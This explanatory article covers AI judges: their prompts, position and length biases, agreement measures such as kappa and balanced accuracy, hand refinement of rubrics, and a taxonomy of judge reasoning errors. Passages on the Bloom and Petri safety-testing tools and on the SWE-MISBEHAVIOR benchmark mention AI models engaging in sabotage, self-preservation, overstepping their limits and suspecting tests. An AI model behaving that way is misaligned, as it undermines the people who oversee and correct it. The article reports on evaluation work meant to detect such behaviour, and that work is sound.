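# Refining the prompts of AI judges and reading their explanations to find reasoning errors

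## What is an AI judge, and how is its accuracy measured?

An AI judge is a large language model that evaluates the output of another AI system. For example, it might read a chatbot's reply to a customer and return a verdict, which can be pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two replies. Usually it also writes a short explanation of its verdict. Researchers call the use of such models "LLM-as-a-judge". When a judge makes mistakes, its builders can retrain the model or edit its instructions. Editing usually takes several rounds. In each round, they run the judge on cases that people have already labelled, read its explanations for clues to why some verdicts differ from the labels, and revise the instructions.

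Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and for many outputs no exact test exists. A program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether a travel article is engaging or a refusal was tactful. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives both reasons for using models as judges, and adds that older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended questions. Judges have since become routine, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in commercial evaluation systems. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' scores with human ratings of bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation in conversations between shoppers and an online store's chatbot.

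### The judge prompt

The judge prompt is everything the judge receives except the item it evaluates. It typically has up to four parts. The invented example below shows them for a judge that checks an airline chatbot's answers about baggage.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | You will read a customer's question, the airline's baggage policy and a chatbot's reply. Decide whether the reply is acceptable. |
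| Rubric | Fail the reply if it contradicts the policy or leaves out a fee that the customer would have to pay. Otherwise pass it. Ignore tone and length. |
| Examples | The policy charges €40 for a bicycle. The reply "Yes, you can check in your bicycle" fails, because it leaves out the fee. The reply "Yes, for €40" passes. |
| Output format | Explain your decision in two or three sentences. Then write PASS or FAIL on a line of its own. |

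The rubric states the criteria and what counts as meeting them. The fixed output format lets a program extract the verdict. The item to be judged follows the prompt, and in this example it consists of the question, the policy and the reply.

Real prompts differ in which parts they include. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues has no examples and only a loose rubric, a list of factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. When they added three worked examples, their GPT-4 judge gave the same verdict in 77.5% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped, up from 65.0%. They kept the version without examples, partly because the longer prompt cost four times as much to run and partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

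In another early design, Microsoft's *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), researchers wrote only the task and the criteria by hand. The model generated the evaluation steps, which were added to the prompt. The judge then filled in a form with a score from 1 to 5. Because models tend to return the same whole number repeatedly, the final score was an average of the possible scores, each weighted by the probability the model gave it. On a benchmark of news summaries, the method reached a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, higher than any earlier metric tested. Removing the generated steps lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.500.

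### Scoring one answer, comparing two

G-Eval scores one text at a time. Zheng and colleagues tested that method and also had the judge choose the better of two answers. Their test set, MT-Bench, consists of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, supplied about 3,000 votes on the answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4's pairwise choices on the first turn agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. This result did much to win acceptance for AI judges, although the figures that include ties are quoted less often.

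Comparing two answers picks up small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of comparisons grows quickly: ten systems make 45 pairs for every question. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments, but the scores can shift when the judge model changes. Either format can include a reference answer. In one test, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

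### Explanation first or verdict first

A judge prompt also fixes the order of explanation and verdict. Language models write from left to right, so an explanation that comes first can affect the verdict, whereas one that comes second can only justify a verdict already on the page. (Neither order guarantees that the explanation names the real cause of the verdict.)

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should explain its verdict before or after giving it. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) recommends always asking ChatGPT to explain its rating, but found no significant difference between explaining before and explaining after. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that had to answer without any explanation became less consistent across most of the tests. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) favours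 giving the verdict first, which produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and a better match between verdict and explanation in seven of eight, though verdicts without any explanation were the most repeatable. The better order probably depends on the judge and the task. Finding out why a judge errs requires an explanation, whether before or after the verdict and whatever its effect on accuracy.

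### Known biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from one half. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Measurements can exaggerate this bias when they read the verdict from the first token (word fragment) the judge would write, as evaluators sometimes do to save money. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined pairs on which the judge would not have started with a verdict. Reversing the order of the answers changed which one won on 89.7% of these pairs when the verdict was read from the first token, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing.

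Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded repetitions. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The bias seems to have faded since then. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their judges, though they tested only one comparison prompt.

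Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's outputs above their merit, and recent studies disagree about it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured their own model's medical answers, including judges whose answers the full panel ranked near the bottom. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten judges gave their own texts with the scores they gave others' texts. Kimi K2.6 scored its own texts 1.09 points higher and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences between the texts. A raw gap in scores is weak evidence of bias because a model's own answers may simply be better or worse than the rest.

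### Measuring agreement

A judge's builders measure its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels, which are reference answers from human raters or a recorded outcome. Suppose people label 100 chatbot replies and mark 20 of them as failing. The judge marks 12 of those 20 as failing, along with 8 of the 80 replies that people passed.

| | Judge fails | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
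| **Humans fail** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Humans pass** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Three measures follow directly from the counts:

- Raw agreement = items with matching verdict and label / all items = (12 + 72) / 100 = 84%
- Fail recall = items that both fail / items that humans fail = 12 / 20 = 0.60
- Pass recall = items that both pass / items that humans pass = 72 / 80 = 0.90

An agreement of 84% sounds respectable until one considers a judge that passes everything. It would agree with the humans 80% of the time and catch no bad reply at all. Chance-corrected measures deal with this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

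chance-corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two common versions differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa multiplies the judge's fail rate by the humans' fail rate, does the same with their pass rates, and adds the two products. In the example that is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Scott's pi averages the judge's and humans' rates for each verdict, then squares the two averages and adds them. The judge and the humans each fail 20 replies in the example, so the averages are 0.2 and 0.8 and pi is also 0.50.

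Kappa and pi give different results for the judge that passes everything. Chance agreement under kappa is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.80, the same as the judge's raw agreement, so kappa is 0. Under pi, the average pass rate is 0.9 and the average fail rate is 0.1, so chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and pi is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to pi in *Judging the Judges* because kappa counts a judge's leniency as part of the chance baseline, and leniency is one of the faults they wanted to detect. They had judges mark answers to trivia questions, a task on which humans almost never disagree. One judge, Llama-3 8B, had raw agreement well above 80% but a pi of only 0.59.

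Raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, are comparable only when they cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for their best judge on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out the items that humans called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

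There is also a case against both kappa and pi. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that these measures depend on how rare failures are. Take the example judge, with its recalls of 0.60 and 0.90, and give it 1,000 replies of which only 50 are bad. It fails 30 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950. Raw agreement rises to 88.5% and kappa falls to 0.29, although the judge has not changed. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the mean of the two recalls, which stays at 0.75 in both cases. Their argument starts from what judges are often for, namely comparing systems by how often they fail:

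measured fail rate = fail recall × true fail rate + (1 − pass recall) × true pass rate

If one chatbot truly fails 20% of the time and another 30%, the example judge reports failure rates of 20% and 25%. The reported difference is the true difference multiplied by fail recall plus pass recall minus 1, which is one half for this judge.

By contrast, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa because lopsided labels were expected. It tested three judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and they reached kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the human consensus. When failures are rare, the arithmetic supports Collot and colleagues. But they assume that the labels are true, and many labels are opinions on which careful raters differ, so correcting for chance still has some value. Reporting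 both recalls beside one chance-corrected figure takes no extra work and shows which kind of error the judge makes.

Disagreement among human annotators sets a practical ceiling on a judge's measured accuracy, whichever measure is used. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge that looked for rubric violations in model responses agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, so further edits to the judge's prompt could hardly have improved its agreement with those labels much. A judge's consistency across repeated runs is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study but was also the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992.

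### Three sets of labelled items

All these figures overstate how good a judge is if they are measured on the items that shaped its prompt. Builders therefore divide their labelled items into three sets before they start. They study the judge's errors on the first set and may copy examples from it into the prompt. They compare candidate prompts on the second set and keep the best. The third, the held-out set, plays no part in writing or choosing the prompt. Builders run the finished judge on it once, as the final test.

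The second set cannot also serve as the third, because choosing the prompt with the highest score also selects for luck. Imagine ten prompts that all have a true fail recall of 0.60, tested on 20 bad replies. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 0.76 on average. This is a form of overfitting, in which a prompt does better on the items used to choose it than on new ones. Collot and colleagues call for the same separation when builders tune a judge's decision threshold. Kleinkop and colleagues, who update a judge's prompt as new feedback arrives, write each revision from the latest batch of records and compare candidates on the previous batch.

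The held-out set also needs enough bad replies. With only 20, a fail recall of 0.60 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so an apparent rise to 0.70 after an edit may be due to chance. Adding good replies does not narrow that margin.

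## How do people refine a judge prompt by hand?

Two practical guides describe in detail how people refine a judge prompt by hand. Hamel Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024) draws on work with more than 30 companies. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) wrote *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* for social scientists who use models to classify texts, a task much like judging.

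### One round, step by step

The steps below combine the two guides. The first four prepare the ground, and the rest make up the refinement round.

1. Decide how much agreement the judge needs for its intended use. The agreement between human raters is a sensible guide.
2. Collect varied items. Husain lists the product's features, the situations it will meet (such as an order number that does not exist) and the kinds of people who use it, then looks for examples of each combination. If real logs are thin, a language model can write the users' messages, but the replies must come from the system under test.
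3. Ask an expert to label each item and write down the reason, in enough detail for a new employee to follow.
4. Draft the judge prompt from the expert's criteria and include a few labelled items as examples.
5. Run the judge on labelled items that are not among those examples.
6. List the disagreements, keeping bad items that the judge passed apart from good items that it failed.
7. Read the human reason beside the judge's explanation and decide whether the fault lies in the label, the prompt or the model.
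8. Correct the label, reword the criterion or add an example close to the boundary.
9. Run the new prompt, and log the date, the prompt version and the agreement.
10. Return to step 6 until the judge reaches the target or the errors stop revealing anything new. Then run it once on the held-out set.

The rubric for the invented airline judge fails any reply that leaves out a fee. Suppose the judge passes the reply "Yes, see our price list for the charge" and explains that the reply mentions a charge. The expert failed the same reply because the customer still does not know what to pay. Comparing the two reasons shows that the rubric is unclear about whether pointing to the fee is enough, which one more sentence would fix.

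Sorting errors by direction (step 6) can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the overall agreement rate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked a GPT-4o-mini judge against 200 model responses that two people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The judge agreed with 93% of the labels, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it passed an unsafe response. Its pass recall was 99% and its fail recall only 88%, so any edit to this prompt should make the judge stricter.

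In a small example from Fang and colleagues, a model scores how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 to 2. The model's scores matched the expert's on three of ten conversations and were one point too high on the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that can count large gaps more heavily than small ones, was 0.222. The model's explanation for the first disputed score described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", so the model had also considered whether the goal was measurable and actionable, which the prompt hadn't asked for. After further rounds of prompt revision, alpha reached 0.894. The first prompt had not defined the three scores, so much of the gain probably came from adding the rubric.

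Husain starts with about 30 labelled items and adds more until no new kinds of failure appear. Fang and colleagues give proportions instead: 10–20% of the labelled items for writing the prompt, 40–60% for comparing candidate prompts and 20–30% for the final test. Researchers who want to report a judge's accuracy tend to label more. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used 200 items, and *DailySafe* (2026) used 300 to check a Claude Opus 5.5 judge of safety and helpfulness. Thirty items are enough to find faults in a prompt but too few to measure how good it is, because an agreement of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 30 items, compared with 3 or 4 points with 300.

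Builders can also use a target fixed in advance to decide when to stop editing. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had three people and two AI judges rate the same 80 samples for safety problems. On the models' reasoning, a judge and a person gave the same rating 84.7% of the time, while two people did so 80.9% of the time. Once a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, further editing mostly fits it to the habits of particular raters.

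### The Honeycomb query judge

Honeycomb sells software that engineers use to monitor their systems. Its Query Assistant turns plain-English requests into database queries, and Husain helped the company build a judge to decide whether those queries are good. A query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question, so checking that it runs is not enough.

Husain's method begins with one "principal domain expert", the person whose judgment matters most to the product. This might be a psychologist for a mental health assistant, and at Honeycomb it was Phillip Carter. A single expert gives the judge one standard to learn, whereas labels from several people may contradict each other, and no prompt can satisfy contradictory labels. The drawback is that nobody can then separate the expert's standard from the expert's quirks, or measure how much two people would agree. *Chain of Risk*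 could measure agreement because it had three raters.

Carter marked queries as good or bad and wrote a critique of each, Husain's term for the human's reason. Several critiques went directly into the judge prompt as worked examples, along with a description of the query language and general guidelines. In one example, a user asks for the slowest trace (the record of one request's path through a system). The query finds the longest duration but does not group the results by trace, so the user sees how the maximum changed over time but not which trace was slowest. In another, a user asks for counts per hour and the query covers exactly one hour. Carter marked it as bad because an hourly pattern needs at least ten hours of data. The user never asked for ten hours, and someone without Carter's experience would probably not have thought to put that requirement in a rubric.

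In each round, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet with the requests, the queries, and the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter filled in his own critiques and verdicts, and Husain used them to edit the prompt by hand. Husain has had little success with software that rewrites prompts automatically. After three rounds, Carter and the judge agreed on more than 90% of the items. About half the queries were bad, so raw agreement was a fair measure. For less balanced data, Husain recommends reporting precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct) and recall.

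Husain says most of the faulty judge prompts he has seen had poor examples. Some had no critiques or very terse ones, and others left out information the expert had used, such as the customer's account details. From the third round on, he also searches for items likely to trigger errors he has already found, while still drawing some at random. This is a good way to find faults, but the judge's agreement with the expert on such a sample will understate how well it does on ordinary items.

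Part of the 90% agreement may have come from Carter moving towards the judge, because he was reading its critiques during the process. He said they made him realise that he "wasn't being consistent" about some edge cases. This could well have improved the standard, but the agreement rate cannot show whether it did. Husain also reports no separate result for held-out items.

### Criteria that change during labelling

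Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed the same thing in a user study, *Who Validates the Validators?* They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short programs and some as judge prompts. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match these marks and reports how many bad outputs these checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly fail.

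The researchers first tested EvalGen without outside users, on 100 product descriptions they had labelled themselves. They chose the criteria and gave EvalGen 16 of the labels. Its four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, compared with 49% for nine checks from SPADE, a fully automatic system. Each set also failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a second task, extracting information from medical conversations, each system caught only a third of the bad outputs.

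Nine practitioners who had built products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Their task was to check a model's lists of the well-known people, companies and other entities named in 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they decided it was enough if most entries were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this process, in which people need criteria to label outputs but work out those criteria by labelling.

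All the participants wanted lists without hashtags, but two of them interpreted this differently. One wanted "#Nike" in a tweet to produce no entry, while the other wanted the entry "Nike". EvalGen gave both the same check for the hash character, which suited only the second participant. Another participant twice marked an output as bad despite thinking it acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks. When asked whether the finished checks matched their marks, the nine participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with four above the midpoint and four below.

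This was a small study, and most participants worked on a task someone else had set. Experts who know their product well may begin with firmer criteria, though Carter knew his product well and still found inconsistencies. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, because the criteria adapt to whatever outputs people see, but the forty-minute sessions were too short to test that. Criteria can probably settle for a fixed collection of items and then shift again when a new model makes new kinds of mistakes.

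Labels from the first round are therefore provisional. Suppose an expert labels 100 lists, the first 30 under the strict proper-noun rule and the other 70 under the relaxed one. If the relaxed rule would change six of the first 30 labels, a judge that applies it perfectly will match only 94% of the labels. Worse, the builders may change the prompt to fit six labels the expert no longer agrees with.

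One remedy is to delay choosing criteria. A participant in the EvalGen study thought everyone should look at 20 or more outputs first. Another is to recheck all the earlier items whenever the rubric changes, keeping each old label beside the new one with a note of the reason, as Fang and colleagues advise for uncertain corrections. Rechecking only the items where the judge disagrees with the label is quicker but biased, because it can raise measured agreement but never lower it. Nobody rechecks the items where the judge and the label are both wrong. *DailySafe* reports 89.7% agreement on safety after inspecting disagreements case by case in this way, so the figure may be slightly too high. Annotators should label the held-out set last, using the final rubric and without seeing the judge's verdicts.

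### Tuning on 540 items and checking on 108

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) took most of these precautions in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They tested whether a model asked to put data into sentences does so less faithfully when the data contradict what it has learned. Nine models wrote sentences from facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, from false versions of those facts and from invented facts. The models produced over 100,000 outputs in four languages, too many to check by hand, so a judge scored each one from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data.

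Most outputs were good, so a random sample would have consisted mainly of fives. To get a more varied sample, the researchers ran a first version of the judge and used its scores to pick 540 outputs. Four researchers labelled these without seeing the judge's scores or the model names. They discussed every unclear case, added the decision to their guidelines, and then reviewed all the scores against the completed guidelines. Next, the researchers edited the judge prompt over several rounds, always running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Once the prompt was final, they labelled 108 more outputs as a held-out set.

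They then ran the finished prompt on four models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

| Judge | 540 tuning items | 108 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
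| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

The researchers had tuned the prompt for DeepSeek, but it came last on both sets and was the only model whose score fell sharply on new items. They suspect overfitting, which fits the pattern because edits aimed at DeepSeek's mistakes would raise its score on the tuning items and do little for the other models. With only 108 items, the size of the drop is uncertain, but the ranking is clear enough. Switching to another model improved agreement more than any rewording could be expected to.

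The choice of judge also changed the study's result. False data lowered faithfulness scores by 0.049 points when Kimi was the judge and by 0.177 points when DeepSeek was. The researchers chose Kimi for its balance of accuracy and cost, but its bias differed between the two groups. On the labelled items, it scored outputs from true data 0.35 points higher than the human annotators did, and outputs from false data only 0.16 points higher. The difference of 0.19 points is nearly four times the effect measured with Kimi, and in the same direction. The labelled items were harder than average, so the bias cannot simply be subtracted, but Kochelka and colleagues conclude that they cannot cleanly separate the small effect from the judge's bias. Anyone who uses a judge to compare two groups should check its errors in each group separately.

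### Two judges from safety testing

Anthropic's tool Bloom tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, such as sabotage or self-preservation. It generates many conversations designed to bring out one behaviour, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly that behaviour appears. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe refining the judge by hand in a loop much like Husain's. They repeatedly read transcripts, noted where the judge went wrong, and revised its instructions and set-up. Once these were final, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 models as judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

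Gupta and colleagues add that these two models probably did best partly because the prompts had been revised in response to their mistakes. In the Czech study, by contrast, the model used for tuning came last. Tuning may help a model without making it the best judge available, so it is worth comparing several models once the prompt is finished. The researchers also looked at the few transcripts that Opus scored low and people scored high, or the reverse, and found no systematic error. But with 40 transcripts spread over 12 behaviours, each behaviour had only three or four, too few to show whether the judge misunderstands it.

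The second case concerns Petri, a tool for broader testing. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment, and a judge then scores the transcript for signs of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The standard judge scores about forty qualities in a single call. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) mainly needed the score for whether the tested model says it suspects a test. They built a version of the judge that scores one quality per call with the same rubric text, and compared both versions with one researcher's ratings of 65 transcripts.

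With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, asking about one quality at a time raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.763 to 0.815. On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard judge scored 1.02 points too low on average, and the new version 0.15 points too low. The wording of the criterion had not changed, so the standard judge was probably less accurate because it had to answer too many questions at once. With the same change, GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.247, and the researchers consider it unusable for this purpose. They chose to average the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the smallest typical error.

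This check has two gaps. First, the rater could read the judges' scores and justifications, so the ratings were not independent of them, although the rater did not know which model was being tested or which judge had given which score. Second, at least one judge had flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so the comparison could not reveal cases where a model voiced suspicion and every judge missed it. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge the second gap. They also used the one-question design to score how closely each test followed its instructions, without human ratings for that measure.

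### Pass or fail, or a score?

The last three judges all return graded scores, which Husain advises against, at least to begin with. He argues that nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, and that different raters draw the line in different places. A team also can't tell from a 3 what to fix. In his experience, scores on standard 1–5 scales also tend not to match what the expert thinks of a reply. Having to choose between pass and fail makes the expert decide what matters, and the finer points can go into a written critique. In one of his examples, an assistant cancels a flight as requested but does not ask for confirmation first. The reply passes, with the missing step recorded in the critique.

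The studies that used scores give Husain's view some support. Kimi K3 matched the human score exactly on only 65.7% of the 540 tuning items, but came within one point on 88.3%. Bloom's judge agreed with people most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale, which suggests that the middle scores meant less.

Grades are still useful where severity matters. One EvalGen participant objected that some criteria must never be broken, while a few failures are acceptable on others. Shankar and colleagues suggest that finer measurements can help developers track down a fault once they know an output is bad. Much of the vagueness in grades also comes from scales whose points nobody has defined. Fang and colleagues use a rubric with only three levels, each with a description and a sample answer. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, naming the day and the materials scores 1, and specifying which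 five articles to read scores 2. A team can also turn scores into passes and fails later, as Gupta and colleagues do by counting a behaviour as present from 7 upwards, but it cannot recover degrees of severity from a list of passes and fails.

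## What mistakes do a judge's explanations reveal, and how is each fixed?

Comparing a judge's explanation with the reason a human gave often shows what kind of mistake led to a wrong verdict. The judge may have misunderstood a criterion, cited a log entry that does not exist, or found the fault but still written PASS. The table sorts these mistakes into eight kinds. Rewording the rubric is the main fix for only the first two kinds in the table. The other six usually require changing the judge's input, adding a check by an ordinary program, using a different model or correcting the label.

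| Error | How it looks in the explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion misread | The judge applies a stricter, looser or different rule from the one in the rubric | Reword the criterion and add an example close to the boundary |
| Criterion missing or ambiguous | The judge's rule is reasonable, but the expert used another that the rubric does not state clearly | Write the expert's rule into the rubric |
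| Evidence misquoted or invented | The judge cites words, numbers or actions that are not in the item | Require exact quotations and check them with a program |
| Faulty inference or calculation | The evidence is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it | Calculate with a program, supply a worked solution or use a stronger model |
| Evidence absent from the input | The judge guesses, or finds "no sign" of something it never received | Supply the missing material and allow the verdict "cannot assess" |
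| Polish credited | The judge praises structure, terminology or confidence where the criterion asks for substance | Make the judge name the fact that meets the criterion, or check the result directly |
| Verdict contradicts explanation | The judge describes a failure and returns a pass, or the reverse | Let a program derive the verdict from the judge's findings |
| Wrong human label | The explanation is correct and the human reason is mistaken | Correct the label and leave the prompt alone |

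Sorting errors this way also requires the exact input the judge received. If a judge writes that a log contains no errors, it may have misread the log, or it may have correctly described an incomplete log. The explanation must also be specific enough to help in choosing a repair. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests judges on pairs of answers in which one contains a planted error, and gives no credit for an explanation that merely calls the other answer better or more accurate.

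### Misread and missing criteria

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no checks of research reports and coding agents' logs. They compared the judges' explanations for wrong verdicts with the reasons humans gave, and found two recurring faults. One is accepting partial evidence as enough. For example, a rubric asked the agent to combine similar tests into a single test that runs with different inputs, and GPT-5.4 passed the work because some tests had this form, although other repetitive tests remained. The other fault is adding a requirement that the rubric doesn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filter for copied code because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

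Editing the criterion that caused the error is safer than telling the judge to be stricter or more flexible, because a general instruction applies to every verdict, including those that were already correct. Peng and colleagues tried both general instructions on six models. On the coding logs, the strict instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible one lowered the accuracy of five of the six models. For the GitHub answer, it would be enough to add one sentence to the criterion: "The answer need not use the word 'necessary'."

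Judges also differ in whether they tend to be too harsh or too lenient. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well chatbots remember their users, used two judges. Among the errors that changed whether an answer counted as correct, the POLLUX judge was too harsh in 37 cases and too lenient in 21, while DeepSeek-R1 was too harsh in 11 and too lenient in 36.

Sometimes the judge applies the rubric sensibly, but the rubric omits a rule that the expert uses. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a model that often found the mistake in a student's proof but penalised it more heavily than the teaching assistants did. It also deducted marks for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip. The model could not have applied the course's conventions without being given them, and the line between a "major" and a "minor" error was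 partly a matter of opinion.

A gap in the rubric can be very narrow. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person rechecked a judge's labels on 521 fields from AI-written bibliography entries. They agreed on 80.4%. In 44 of the 102 disagreements, the judge recorded an error where the person recorded a partial match. One cause was the entry type, such as journal article or conference paper. The person counted related types as a partial match, while the judge counted any difference as an error. Adding one sentence to the rubric would probably fix most of those cases.

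Mistakes on vague criteria take more work to fix. *RubricEval* (2026) found that most judges were weak at judging whether a response stays on topic, completes the task or meets a quality requirement. These criteria lack clear cut-offs, so the experts have to agree on one for each before it can be written into the prompt.

### Invented and missing evidence

The best evidence that many of a judge's errors don't come from the rubric is a study of handwritten mathematics. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) had three models grade photographs of 600 student solutions that instructors had also graded. For each disagreement, the researchers read the model's output and decided whether it had misread the handwriting or misapplied the rubric. They attribute 87% of the errors of the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, to misreading,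 but that figure appears to be an average over five questions. Weighting the questions by their number of disagreements gives about 75%, because the two exam questions produced most of the errors and had a larger share of rubric mistakes. A perfect rubric would therefore have removed only about a quarter of this judge's errors.

The model sometimes "transcribed" text that the student had not written, most often when the photo was blurred or sideways. Some of this text resembled the reference solution. Levine and colleagues have since let students upload screenshots directly, and they suggest showing students the transcription before they submit.

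A reference answer can mislead a judge of typed text as well. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 cases in which a judge mistook the reference answer in its prompt for the work of the AI agent it was judging. One agent had to find unusual values in a table and answered that there were none. The judge praised the agent for identifying two and described them in detail, but both came from the reference answer.

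A simple program can catch much of the evidence a judge invents by searching the item for the judge's quotations. Kuiper, in *Iterative Prompt Refinement via Knowledge Alignment*, does this for a model that screens medical abstracts for a review. The model lists the words it relied on, and the system discards any that do not occur in the title or abstract. Another call to the same model checks which of the review's criteria the remaining words support, to find any it overlooked. Without this second check, the share of relevant studies found fell from 0.962 to 0.861 and varied much more between runs. Neither check would reliably catch a genuine quotation taken out of context.

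Rewording the rubric cannot help if the judge never received the evidence it needs. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for building judges, includes a "cannot assess" verdict for this case, and the builder decides whether to skip the criterion or give it no credit, partial credit or a failing mark. The verdict also makes it easy to count how often evidence is missing. Sometimes the builder cannot supply the evidence because it does not exist in a usable form. Fang and colleagues give the example of personality traits, which social media posts reveal only weakly.

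A judge can also miss evidence buried in a long input. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, judges and people disagreed mostly on runs with exceptionally long logs. The researchers suspect that the judges lost track of how much computing the agent had used in total, and a program could calculate that total instead. Asking fewer questions at a time also helps, as it did with Petri's judge. In Peng and colleagues' study, where the coding logs averaged about 49,000 tokens, putting four or five criteria in one call lowered the accuracy of every judge tested, often by more than ten points.

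### Faulty reasoning, polish and contradictory verdicts

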